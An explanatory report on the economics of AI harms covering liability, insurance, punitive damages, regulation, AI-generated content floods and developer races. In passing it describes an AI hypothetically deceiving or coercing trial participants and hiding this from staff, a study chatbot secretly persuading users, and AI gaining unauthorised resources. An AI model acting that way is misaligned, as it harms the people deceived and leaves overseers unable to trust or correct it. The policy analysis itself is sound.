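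Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure themselves against injury, leaving them worse off unless the gain in safety outweighs the added cost. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case, based on who can reduce the risk that remains after precautions and who can insure against it. He rejects strict liability for AI financial advice because a market crash hits all clients at once, so nobody can insure against it. An AI catastrophe would also be very hard to insure against, but developers have far more control over that risk than a financial adviser has over the stock market (own analysis).

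### The law in December 2026

Most US tort law is state law, and it does not clearly make AI developers strictly liable. People can sue for negligence or, if a product was defective, under product liability law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for judges, published in 1998, changed the test for a defective design. Courts that follow it weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Most dangerous behaviour by an AI model would probably count as a design defect (own analysis), so a developer might not be strictly liable even if courts treat its model as a product.

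Developers also dispute that AI is a product and argue that state product liability laws don't apply to them, according to *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026). Tsalidis works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The institute's model bill (2026) would classify the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. According to the bill's findings, developers use contracts to shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test the underlying model.

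The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. De Chiara, Manna and Singh note in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Victims will not have to prove negligence, but they will have to show that the product was defective, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

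De Chiara and colleagues also ask whether the developer or the business that operates an AI system should be liable when the system makes things up. They find that making the operator liable can be worthwhile only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. A hospital can check an AI system's medical advice, but it can do little to stop a stranger from using the same model to help design a virus. That is a reason to keep liability for catastrophes with the developer (own analysis).

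### Punitive damages for near misses

If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, a court could instead make it pay for smaller accidents that show how close it came to causing one. Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

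A system capable of this might have done something much worse. Suppose the jury finds that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was $2 billion, so Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each participant. Developers would then have a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe even though they could never pay for one.

The rarer such warnings are, the larger the award has to be. If only one in ten such systems would cause a revealing accident, a developer facing a $2 billion award expects to pay $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion to match a risk of $2 billion. A company with $50 billion could pay the full award only if the chance of a revealing accident were at least 4% (own calculations). Weil acknowledges that the method works badly if developers can be confident that no such accident will happen. It may also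 lead them to prevent small accidents in ways that do little about large ones.

US courts would have to change their approach to punitive damages, which they normally award only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to make a large multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. State courts could make the change, but Weil would prefer legislation so that developers know the rules before anyone is hurt.

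Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that accidents that are good evidence of a larger danger may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates of that danger would vary widely. A developer might conclude that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that a jury would at least know how the system had failed, while a regulator deciding in advance would not.

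Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for more capable models. A developer would be allowed to release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead.

### The nuclear model

US nuclear plant operators already have compulsory insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much they can owe after an accident and requires them to arrange cover up to that limit. As of 2024, each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. There are about 95 reactors, so the two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to deal with any damage beyond that.

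Trout proposes making AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophes that harm bystanders. Developers would also be exclusively liable, so victims could claim only from them and not from users or other businesses. This would make a few well-informed companies clearly responsible for the risk. Because victims would not have to prove fault, developers would also have less opportunity to avoid payment through clever legal work.

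Weil objects that the nuclear model compensates victims but does too little to prevent the worst accidents. With liability limited to $16 billion, the company in the training example would expect to pay $16 million, even less than the $50 million it expects to pay without a limit (own calculation). Weil thinks a limit may be acceptable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but that they don't know how to do this for advanced AI.

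Trout proposes a government programme to cover the risks that private insurers can't. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. This is effectively a tax paid in advance, so it has the problems described earlier. Such a fee can easily fail to reward safety. In the nuclear industry, the government set the fee for indemnifying each plant by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

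To estimate AI risks better, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 15% of experts to rate a disaster as likely but 30% do so, that answer earns a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Because developers benefit from lower fees, the government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The method reveals what experts believe, but they can all be wrong (own analysis).

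Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects that several developers support. The standard formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that benefits the whole industry, but it gives developers a reason to collude by funding one another's projects.

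### Making developers pay for one another

The second layer of nuclear liability coverage makes operators pay for one another's accidents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, modelled on the funds that US states use to pay claims when an insurance company fails. If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the other developers would cover the rest.

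Suppose the developer with $50 billion has rivals that could together pay the other $950 billion. The developer's training run then costs the rivals $950 million in expectation. The $200 million of safety work would reduce the rivals' expected costs by $475 million and the developer's by $25 million, so the rivals would gain even if they paid for all of it (own calculation). Coase's bargaining becomes more plausible when a few large companies bear the risk instead of the whole public.

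One worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman answers that other companies would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so that company would have as much to lose as it does now, and its rivals would have a new reason to watch it. But Friedman notes that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if it was close to an important safety breakthrough, or if a less careful company then bought its technology.

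Deciding how much each company should contribute is harder. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. Like the nuclear fee, this formula would charge a careful company and a reckless one of the same size about the same amount (own analysis). Rivals may also be unable to see what happens inside one another's laboratories, and an agreement to restrain a dangerous developer could become an excuse to restrain a competitor. Friedman would still exempt safety agreements from antitrust law to remove any legal doubt.

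Even the industry's combined money may not be enough to cover a catastrophic accident. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A similar disaster caused by AI would probably also destroy much of the value of the companies expected to pay for it (own analysis).

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money to cover a disaster before it happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how a developer could use one. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them interest every year. If a specified AI disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes towards covering the damage and the investors lose it. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

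The proposal assumes that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that amount for taking the risk. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of its cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide about $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. Developers with better independent safety ratings would pay less.

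Investors could not escape the loss by going bankrupt, because the money would already be set aside. But $500 million is 0.05% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion, which is at most 0.5% of that loss (own calculation).

The bond also needs a clear rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying when an AI system gains unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources would be quicker, but the payout might not match the harm done. An AI disaster would also probably make AI shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas hurricanes have little effect on share prices. That makes the bonds less attractive to investors who already own AI shares, although some might combine them with bets against technology companies.

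### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Insurance also creates moral hazard, which an insurer can counter by inspecting clients, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful clients are, and to weaken it when they can't. The requirement to insure may also keep some companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

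In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collects evidence for and against regulation by insurance. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Studies of environmental damage, including one on drilling, suggest that companies protected by bankruptcy cause more harm and that compulsory insurance can help. But insurers have also charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking, and helped clients avoid liability by hiding information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the paper.

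Trout concludes that insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that harm bystanders, who can't punish a careless company the way its customers can. Founders of young companies are often overconfident, and each developer has too little reason to pay for safety research that benefits its rivals. An insurer that covered all the major developers would gain from such research whichever of them used it.

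The size of the policies limits what insurers can achieve. Trout estimates that private insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. At a fair price, such a policy would add $20 million to the cost of the training run, or $10 million if the company did the safety work. The $10 million discount would not cover the $200 million cost of the work, and the insurer would not insist on the work to save only $10 million in expected claims (own calculation). An insurer is more likely to insist on cheap precautions that the company has overlooked.

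Trout recommends that governments require insurance only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally one owned jointly by the developers. With no competitors, the insurer would have less reason to underprice the risk. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because that would only move money within the company. A single insurer would also have great power over who could develop AI, and its owners might use it to keep new companies out (own analysis).

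### What insurers cover and exclude

When Trout's study appeared in December 2025, developers still relied mostly on ordinary business policies that did not mention AI. Insurance for professional errors might pay if an AI agent gave wrong information or wrote faulty code. General liability insurance might pay if AI in a physical product injured someone, and some cyber policies might cover a security weakness that AI created. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the harms seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous.

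Insurers have begun to specify whether their policies cover AI. Trout reports that more of them are adding AI exclusions, while a few have started to offer explicit AI cover. Guerreiro and colleagues (May 2026) also mention efforts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

Existing policies offer little protection against a catastrophe. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the total payment for any single mistake. If a policy's limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

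### When regulation does better than liability

Economic models disagree about whether liability is better than regulating in advance. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability does better in many scenarios. In its model, companies choose between two technologies that might each turn out to be harmful, and people learn about the harm by using them. In the paper's ranking, liability does at least as well as a tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

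The table gives an example that fits his assumptions (own calculation). Technology A is useful but known to be harmful. Technology B is less useful, and nobody yet knows whether it is harmful.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the company | $12 million | $4 million |
| Harm to others | $9 million | 50% chance of $6 million |
| Expected net benefit to society | $3 million | $1 million |
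| Company's expected gain under a tax on known harm | $3 million | $4 million |
| Company's expected gain under liability | $3 million | $2 million |

Under the tax, the company chooses B, because the government taxes only harm already demonstrated. Under liability, it chooses A, because it may have to pay if B proves harmful. It chooses A even though Gans assumes that a company can't pay more than the technology is worth, which limits its payment for B to $4 million.

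Liability's advantage over a tax depends on when the government can impose the tax. A tax on expected harm would charge $3 million for B, so it would also lead the company to choose A. Gans proves that such a tax can achieve the best outcome under certain assumptions, but thinks it may be politically difficult to tax a technology before anyone has shown it is harmful.

The advantage also depends on the harm being moderate. Suppose B might do $6 billion of harm instead of $6 million. The company would still expect to pay only $2 million, so it would use B if A were unavailable. The expected harm to others would be $3 billion (own calculation). Gans says that very large known harms strengthen the case for a ban.

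In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) consider a product, such as a self-driving car, that can cause both ordinary accidents and a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. They find that courts can help by making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents, which discourages it from giving the AI too much control without human supervision.

Suppose a company's cars cause $100 million of ordinary harm a year, and their expected catastrophic harm is another $50 million. If the company has to pay 150% of the ordinary harm, it pays $150 million, which equals the total expected harm. Research that reduces both kinds of harm by a tenth saves society and the company $15 million each. But research that prevents only the catastrophe saves society $50 million and the company nothing (own illustration).

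For research of this second sort, Chen and Hua find that liability can't produce a fully efficient result. In the version of their paper published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that they expect regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better. Weil's punitive damages could in principle reward such research, because they depend on the jury's estimate of the catastrophic risk itself, but only if the jury could tell that the research had worked (own analysis).

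Gans's model and Chen and Hua's model can both be right because they cover different harms. Gans mostly considers harms that a sufficiently useful technology can outweigh and that its users can largely pay for, while Chen and Hua add a harm that nobody can pay for. Guerreiro and colleagues assume disagreement about the risk, which weakens liability even when developers can pay in full.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability and regulation more generally on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For AI, developers' better knowledge of the risk and the cost of inspecting many harmless systems favour liability, while developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe and the difficulty of tracing its cause favour regulation (own analysis).

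*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using only one, because regulators lack knowledge and liability deters less when injurers can't pay or victims don't sue. For the training run, a regulator could require the $200 million of safety work, which the company would not do voluntarily. Liability would still give the company a reason to take cheaper precautions that the regulator had not thought of (own analysis). Ramakrishnan (2026) discusses how US negligence law should apply to advanced AI, and also calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

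## False and low-quality content

Liability works best when someone suffers a large loss and can prove who caused it, but false and low-quality content often harms many people only slightly, by wasting a few minutes of each person's time or leading them to make a small mistake.

Information pollution is false or low-quality content that makes it harder for people to find out what is true or what deserves their attention. It was common before AI, but AI has made convincing text, images and video much cheaper to produce. The table separates the harms by who suffers them and how (own analysis).

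| Who loses | How | Kind of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user who gets a false answer | The service is worse than it seemed | Hidden quality, between parties to a contract |
| A person shown in a deepfake | Fear, distress or a ruined reputation | Technological externality |
| Readers, reviewers and platforms | Time spent sorting good from bad | Technological externality (congestion) |
| Honest applicants and authors | Good work no longer stands out | Externality caused by hidden information |
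| Publishers whose readers switch to AI answers | Lost sales and advertising | Pecuniary externality, unless useful work stops |

### Misled users and people in deepfakes

Suppose a chatbot company could spend $1 a month per user on checking answers, which would save each user $5 worth of mistakes. Users would pay for the checks if they could see the difference, but if they can't, the company earns $1 more per user by skipping them. Independent accuracy tests would let users see the difference, and liability to customers would make the company pay for the mistakes. A user who repeats a false answer can also mislead people who have no contract with the company, and those people's losses are external (own analysis).

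A deepfake is a fake image, video or recording of a real person. The person it shows took no part in making it, and nobody gains what they lose. They can point to the fake and describe the damage, so suing makes sense if they can find its maker. A tax would be a strange remedy because it would let people pay for permission to humiliate someone (own analysis). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that taxes may be poorly suited to violations of rights, such as loss of privacy.

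A platform can remove a fake even when nobody can find its maker. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

### A flood of papers at arXiv

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a free online server, before other scientists have formally reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check each submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

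This is congestion, like traffic on a crowded road. Each paper takes up moderators' time and delays other papers, but the author is not charged for either. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks.

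Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit only two papers a month and have only three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That is an increase of 4.4%, but October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only 1.1% (own calculation). There might have been more submissions without the cap. A per-person cap can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit.

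Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties how much science gets published to moderators' time rather than to how much science people do. Researchers with AI tools can now answer some questions in days instead of months, and rejected papers also count towards their limit.

### A cap or a fee

arXiv could instead charge for each submission. Suppose checking one paper costs $50 in moderators' time and delays to others. A productive researcher writes five papers every month, each worth $500. A student writes one that is also worth $500. A third person uses AI to mass-produce ten papers worth $10 each. For now, assume that a paper is worth the same to its author as to society (own calculation).

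| | No rule | Cap of two | $50 fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's papers | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Student's papers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mass-produced papers | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of all papers | $3,100 | $1,520 | $3,000 |
| Cost of checking them | $800 | $250 | $300 |
| Net benefit | $2,300 | $1,270 | $2,700 |

The fee does best because it stops only the papers that are worth less than they cost to check. Here the cap is worse than no rule because it blocks three good papers a month. The $300 in fees is a transfer from authors to arXiv.

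The result changes if authors' gains don't reflect a paper's value. Suppose a university pays its staff $100 for every paper, however useless. The mass producer would then pay the fee on all ten, while the cap would still stop eight. If the student's paper were worth $1,000 to other scientists but only $40 to the student, the fee would keep it out.

A refundable deposit could avoid some of these problems (own analysis). Authors would pay $50 and get it back if moderators accepted the paper. An author with a 2% rejection rate would lose an average of $1 a paper, while one with a 90% rejection rate would lose $45. But moderators would still have to check the papers, and a wrong rejection would cost the author $50.

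arXiv also punishes carelessness. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. This works like liability, because the offence is visible and the author has signed it. However, the research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that anyone can police it on a large scale. If a suspension costs an author $2,000 and moderators catch 1% of offending papers, the expected penalty is only $20 a paper (own calculation).

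### When anyone can write a good application

Employers used to learn something from a carefully written job application, because writing one took effort. Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* explained how such effort can reveal ability. If a signal takes able people less effort than others, it may be worthwhile only for them. AI removes this difference by letting everyone produce a polished letter with almost no effort.

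Losing a signal isn't always bad for society. Suppose two programmers apply for similar jobs. One does work worth $200 and the other does work worth $100, but employers can't tell them apart and pay each $150. Then suppose writing a tailored letter takes $30 worth of effort for the better programmer and $110 for the other. Only the better programmer writes one, so employers pay that programmer $200 and the other $100.

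| | With letters | Without letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better programmer's pay, minus effort | $170 | $150 |
| Other programmer's pay | $100 | $150 |
| Total | $270 | $300 |

The programmers produce $300 worth of work either way. The letter moves $50 from one to the other and wastes $30 of effort, so society gains if AI makes the letter useless. But signals can help employers give people the right jobs. Suppose one of the jobs produces an extra $100 if the better programmer does it, and the employer keeps that gain. Without letters, employers get the match right only half the time, so they lose $50 on average, which is more than the $30 of effort saved (own calculation).

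Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured both effects on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used an AI model to score how closely each application fitted the job, and click records to measure how long applicants spent on each application.

Before ChatGPT, employers valued applications tailored to the job. Raising an application's tailoring score by one standard deviation (the typical spread between applications) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers with higher scores were also more likely to complete the job. After AI writing tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would finish the work.

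Other things changed in the same years, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if applications took no effort to write and revealed nothing about the applicant.

| | Change when applications reveal nothing |
| --- | --- |
| How often employers hire the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| How often employers hire the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
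| Workers' total gains | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | Up by less than 1% |
| Workers' and employers' gains together | −1% |

The 1% loss allows for the writing effort that workers save, so in this market the signal was worth slightly more than the effort of producing it. Most of the fall in wages is a transfer to employers, who save on pay but get less able workers. The total understates the loss to able workers because they tend to ask for higher pay, and employers who can't recognise ability choose more by price. Choosing by price would have done much less harm if the ablest workers had also been the cheapest.

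Employers can look for other signals when AI makes cover letters less informative. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing applications in April 2023. The link between tailored letters and replies from employers weakened by 52%, while the link between replies and workers' reputation scores strengthened by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but they call this result preliminary. Relying on reputation may make it harder for newcomers to get their first job.

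Freelancer.com suffers from congestion too. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The site already combines a cap with a fee. When Cui and colleagues studied it, free members could apply for 6 jobs a month, while those paying $4.99 could apply for 50. Each extra application cost about 11 cents (own calculation), which does little to discourage applications for jobs people are unlikely to get.

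A higher application fee could discourage careless applications without wasting effort, because the website receives the fee, whereas nobody gets back the hours applicants once spent on letters (own analysis). It would also keep out able applicants who are short of money. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening methods that AI can't fool, or short trial jobs that let employers see someone's work.

### Publishers and question-and-answer sites

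When readers get a recipe or a news summary from a chatbot instead of a website, the website loses advertising income. As with authors' lost sales, society loses only if the website stops producing work that readers and chatbots still rely on.

Question-and-answer sites depend on mostly unpaid contributors. When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, the answer stays there for anyone with the same problem, while a private conversation with a chatbot helps only the person having it.

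*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The comparison sites were similar Russian and Chinese platforms, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the average quality of posts didn't change significantly, so the site was losing more than beginners' repeated questions.

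A drop in posts doesn't prove that people know less. Suppose answering a question in public takes $10 worth of someone's time and saves 100 later readers $1 each. If a chatbot can help those readers just as well, nothing is lost when the answer is never posted. But if the question is about new software and the chatbot gets it wrong, society loses $90 when the answer is never posted (own calculation). The harm is therefore greatest for new knowledge, and the natural remedy is to reward people for publishing it. A charge on chatbots would do this only if the money went to contributors (own analysis).

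### Whether false AI content changes beliefs

AI can be very persuasive in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters. AI shifted people's political views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, because it supplied more information faster. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

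Persuasion harms nobody if it leads people to the truth, but AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, depending on its instructions. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

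In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the change in people's views remained after a month. AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. These experiments may therefore overstate the effect of fake articles and posts that people scroll past (own analysis).

People in such experiments have agreed to a conversation about a particular topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point,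 compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world, although successful secret campaigns would be hard to notice. Even a small effect could matter if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction. Among 100 million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point is a million people (own calculation).

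### Small losses spread over millions

If a deepfake costs one person $200,000 in lost work, that person has a good reason to sue. If a false story wastes 5 cents' worth of time for each of 10 million people, the total loss is larger, at $500,000, but nobody will go to court over 5 cents. Even in a joint lawsuit, the plaintiffs would have to show who believed the story and how much each person lost (own analysis).

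Political falsehoods are even harder to remedy. If a false story changes an election result, the harm also falls on people who never saw it, and no court can determine how each of them would have fared otherwise. A government that taxed or punished political falsehoods would have to decide what was false, and could use that power against its critics.

### Marks, platform duties, fees and caps

Where lawsuits fail, a government or platform can act before the content spreads. The table compares the main options by whom they affect and how they burden honest people (own analysis).

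| Remedy | Whom it affects | Cost to honest people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance marks | Makers whose tools add a mark | Others may distrust genuine content without one |
| Platform duties | Anyone who posts on the platform | Some genuine posts disappear |
| Fees | Senders who gain little from each item | Money, which matters most to the poor |
| Caps | Senders with many items and one account | Productive people have to wait |

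A provenance mark shows where content came from. An AI company can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its model's output so that software can detect it later. Makers of fakes can avoid watermarks by using a model that doesn't add them or by altering the output. A camera can attach a digital signature to each photograph, and this signature is very hard to forge and reveals later changes. Signatures give honest photographers a new way to show that their pictures are real, replacing the one they have lost. People may start to doubt genuine photographs from old phones that can't add signatures.

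Knowing where content came from also doesn't show whether it is true, because a person can lie in an unaltered video and AI can write an accurate article. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A mark wouldn't solve arXiv's problem either, since arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research is sound.

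Platform duties can reduce harm even when whoever made the content is anonymous, but requiring platforms to screen every post leads to many wrongful removals. Suppose 1% of a million posts are fakes, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly removing 1% of genuine posts. It removes 9,000 fakes and 9,900 genuine posts (own calculation). A duty to respond to complaints, like the one in the Take It Down Act, affects far fewer posts. It helps people who know that someone has faked their image, but it doesn't address false stories that harm nobody in particular.

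Fees and caps can reduce congestion without anyone having to judge what is true, but for the same reason they do little to stop a single damaging lie. A political campaign would willingly pay 11 cents, or $50, to publish a fake that might win an election. Caps also depend on knowing who is sending the content, because someone with 50 accounts gets 50 allowances, whereas with a fee that person would have to pay on every account. Gault reports that arXiv made false accounts harder to create in January 2026, when it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

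## Racing between AI developers

arXiv can impose its cap on every author at once, but nobody has yet set a binding speed limit for all AI developers. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. Companies may therefore keep up a pace that most of them think is too fast.

A race is better seen as a cause of harms than as a harm itself. When one developer speeds up, its rivals lose profit, which is a transfer. Several companies may also waste money by paying for the same discovery. Racing also gives every company a stronger reason to cut back on safety, and the added danger to bystanders is a technological externality. That danger could be a far larger harm than the lost profit or the duplicated work.

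### Profit taken from rivals

Business stealing is profit gained by taking customers from rivals instead of creating new value. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) studies industries in which each new firm must pay a fixed set-up cost. If a newcomer causes existing firms to produce less, entry is worth more to the newcomer than to society. Too many firms therefore tend to enter when they all sell the same product.

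Suppose a company has 100 million subscribers, who each pay $100 a year for its AI model and cost $20 a year to serve. A rival spends $3 billion training an equally good model, and both models will be out of date in a year. The price falls to $90, the number of subscribers rises to 110 million, and the two companies each serve half of them (own calculation).

| | Effect of the rival's entry |
| --- | --- |
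| Rival's profit, after paying for training | +$0.85 billion |
| First company's profit | −$4.15 billion |
| Subscribers | +$1.05 billion |
| Total | −$2.25 billion |

The first company's loss is a transfer because the rival and the subscribers together gain more than the first company loses, not counting training costs. Society is worse off because the second model cost $3 billion and created only $0.75 billion of new value, by serving 10 million more people.

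Making the rival compensate the first company would prevent this waste, but it would also keep out rivals with better models. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, which studies 135 US cities, notes that lower prices or more variety can offset business stealing. In the example, the second model would be worth its cost if each of its subscribers valued it at about $41 a year more than the first model.

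### Paying several times for one discovery

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race in which firms invest in research and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm ignores the chance that a rival would soon have made the same discovery, so firms as a group can spend too much.

In a simple version, one laboratory's expected prize is

V × h / (H + r)

where V is the value of the discovery, h is the laboratory's yearly chance of success, H is the combined chance of all the laboratories, and r is the interest rate. Suppose the discovery is worth $40 billion, the interest rate is 5%, and each laboratory must spend $10 billion for a 10% chance each year (own calculation).

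| Laboratories | Average wait | Expected value of the discovery today | Value minus all spending | Profit of each laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 years | $26.7 billion | $16.7 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 2 | 5 years | $32.0 billion | $12.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 3 | 3.3 years | $34.3 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 4 | 2.5 years | $35.6 billion | −$4.4 billion | −$1.1 billion |

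Three laboratories enter the race, although one would be best. The third expects to win $11.4 billion but adds only $2.3 billion of value by bringing the discovery forward. The other $9.1 billion comes out of its rivals' expected winnings.

The result changes if the winner captures only part of the benefit. If the discovery were worth $400 billion to society and still $40 billion to the winner, four laboratories would be best, but only three would enter. A race to cure a disease could therefore be too slow even if laboratories duplicated much of the work.

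### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety AI developers give up to finish first. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

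Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A high µ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5, e is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning rises by 0.03/1.5, or 2 percentage points, which adds 0.02 to its expected payoff. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, so it subtracts only 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. Both teams therefore cut their safety.

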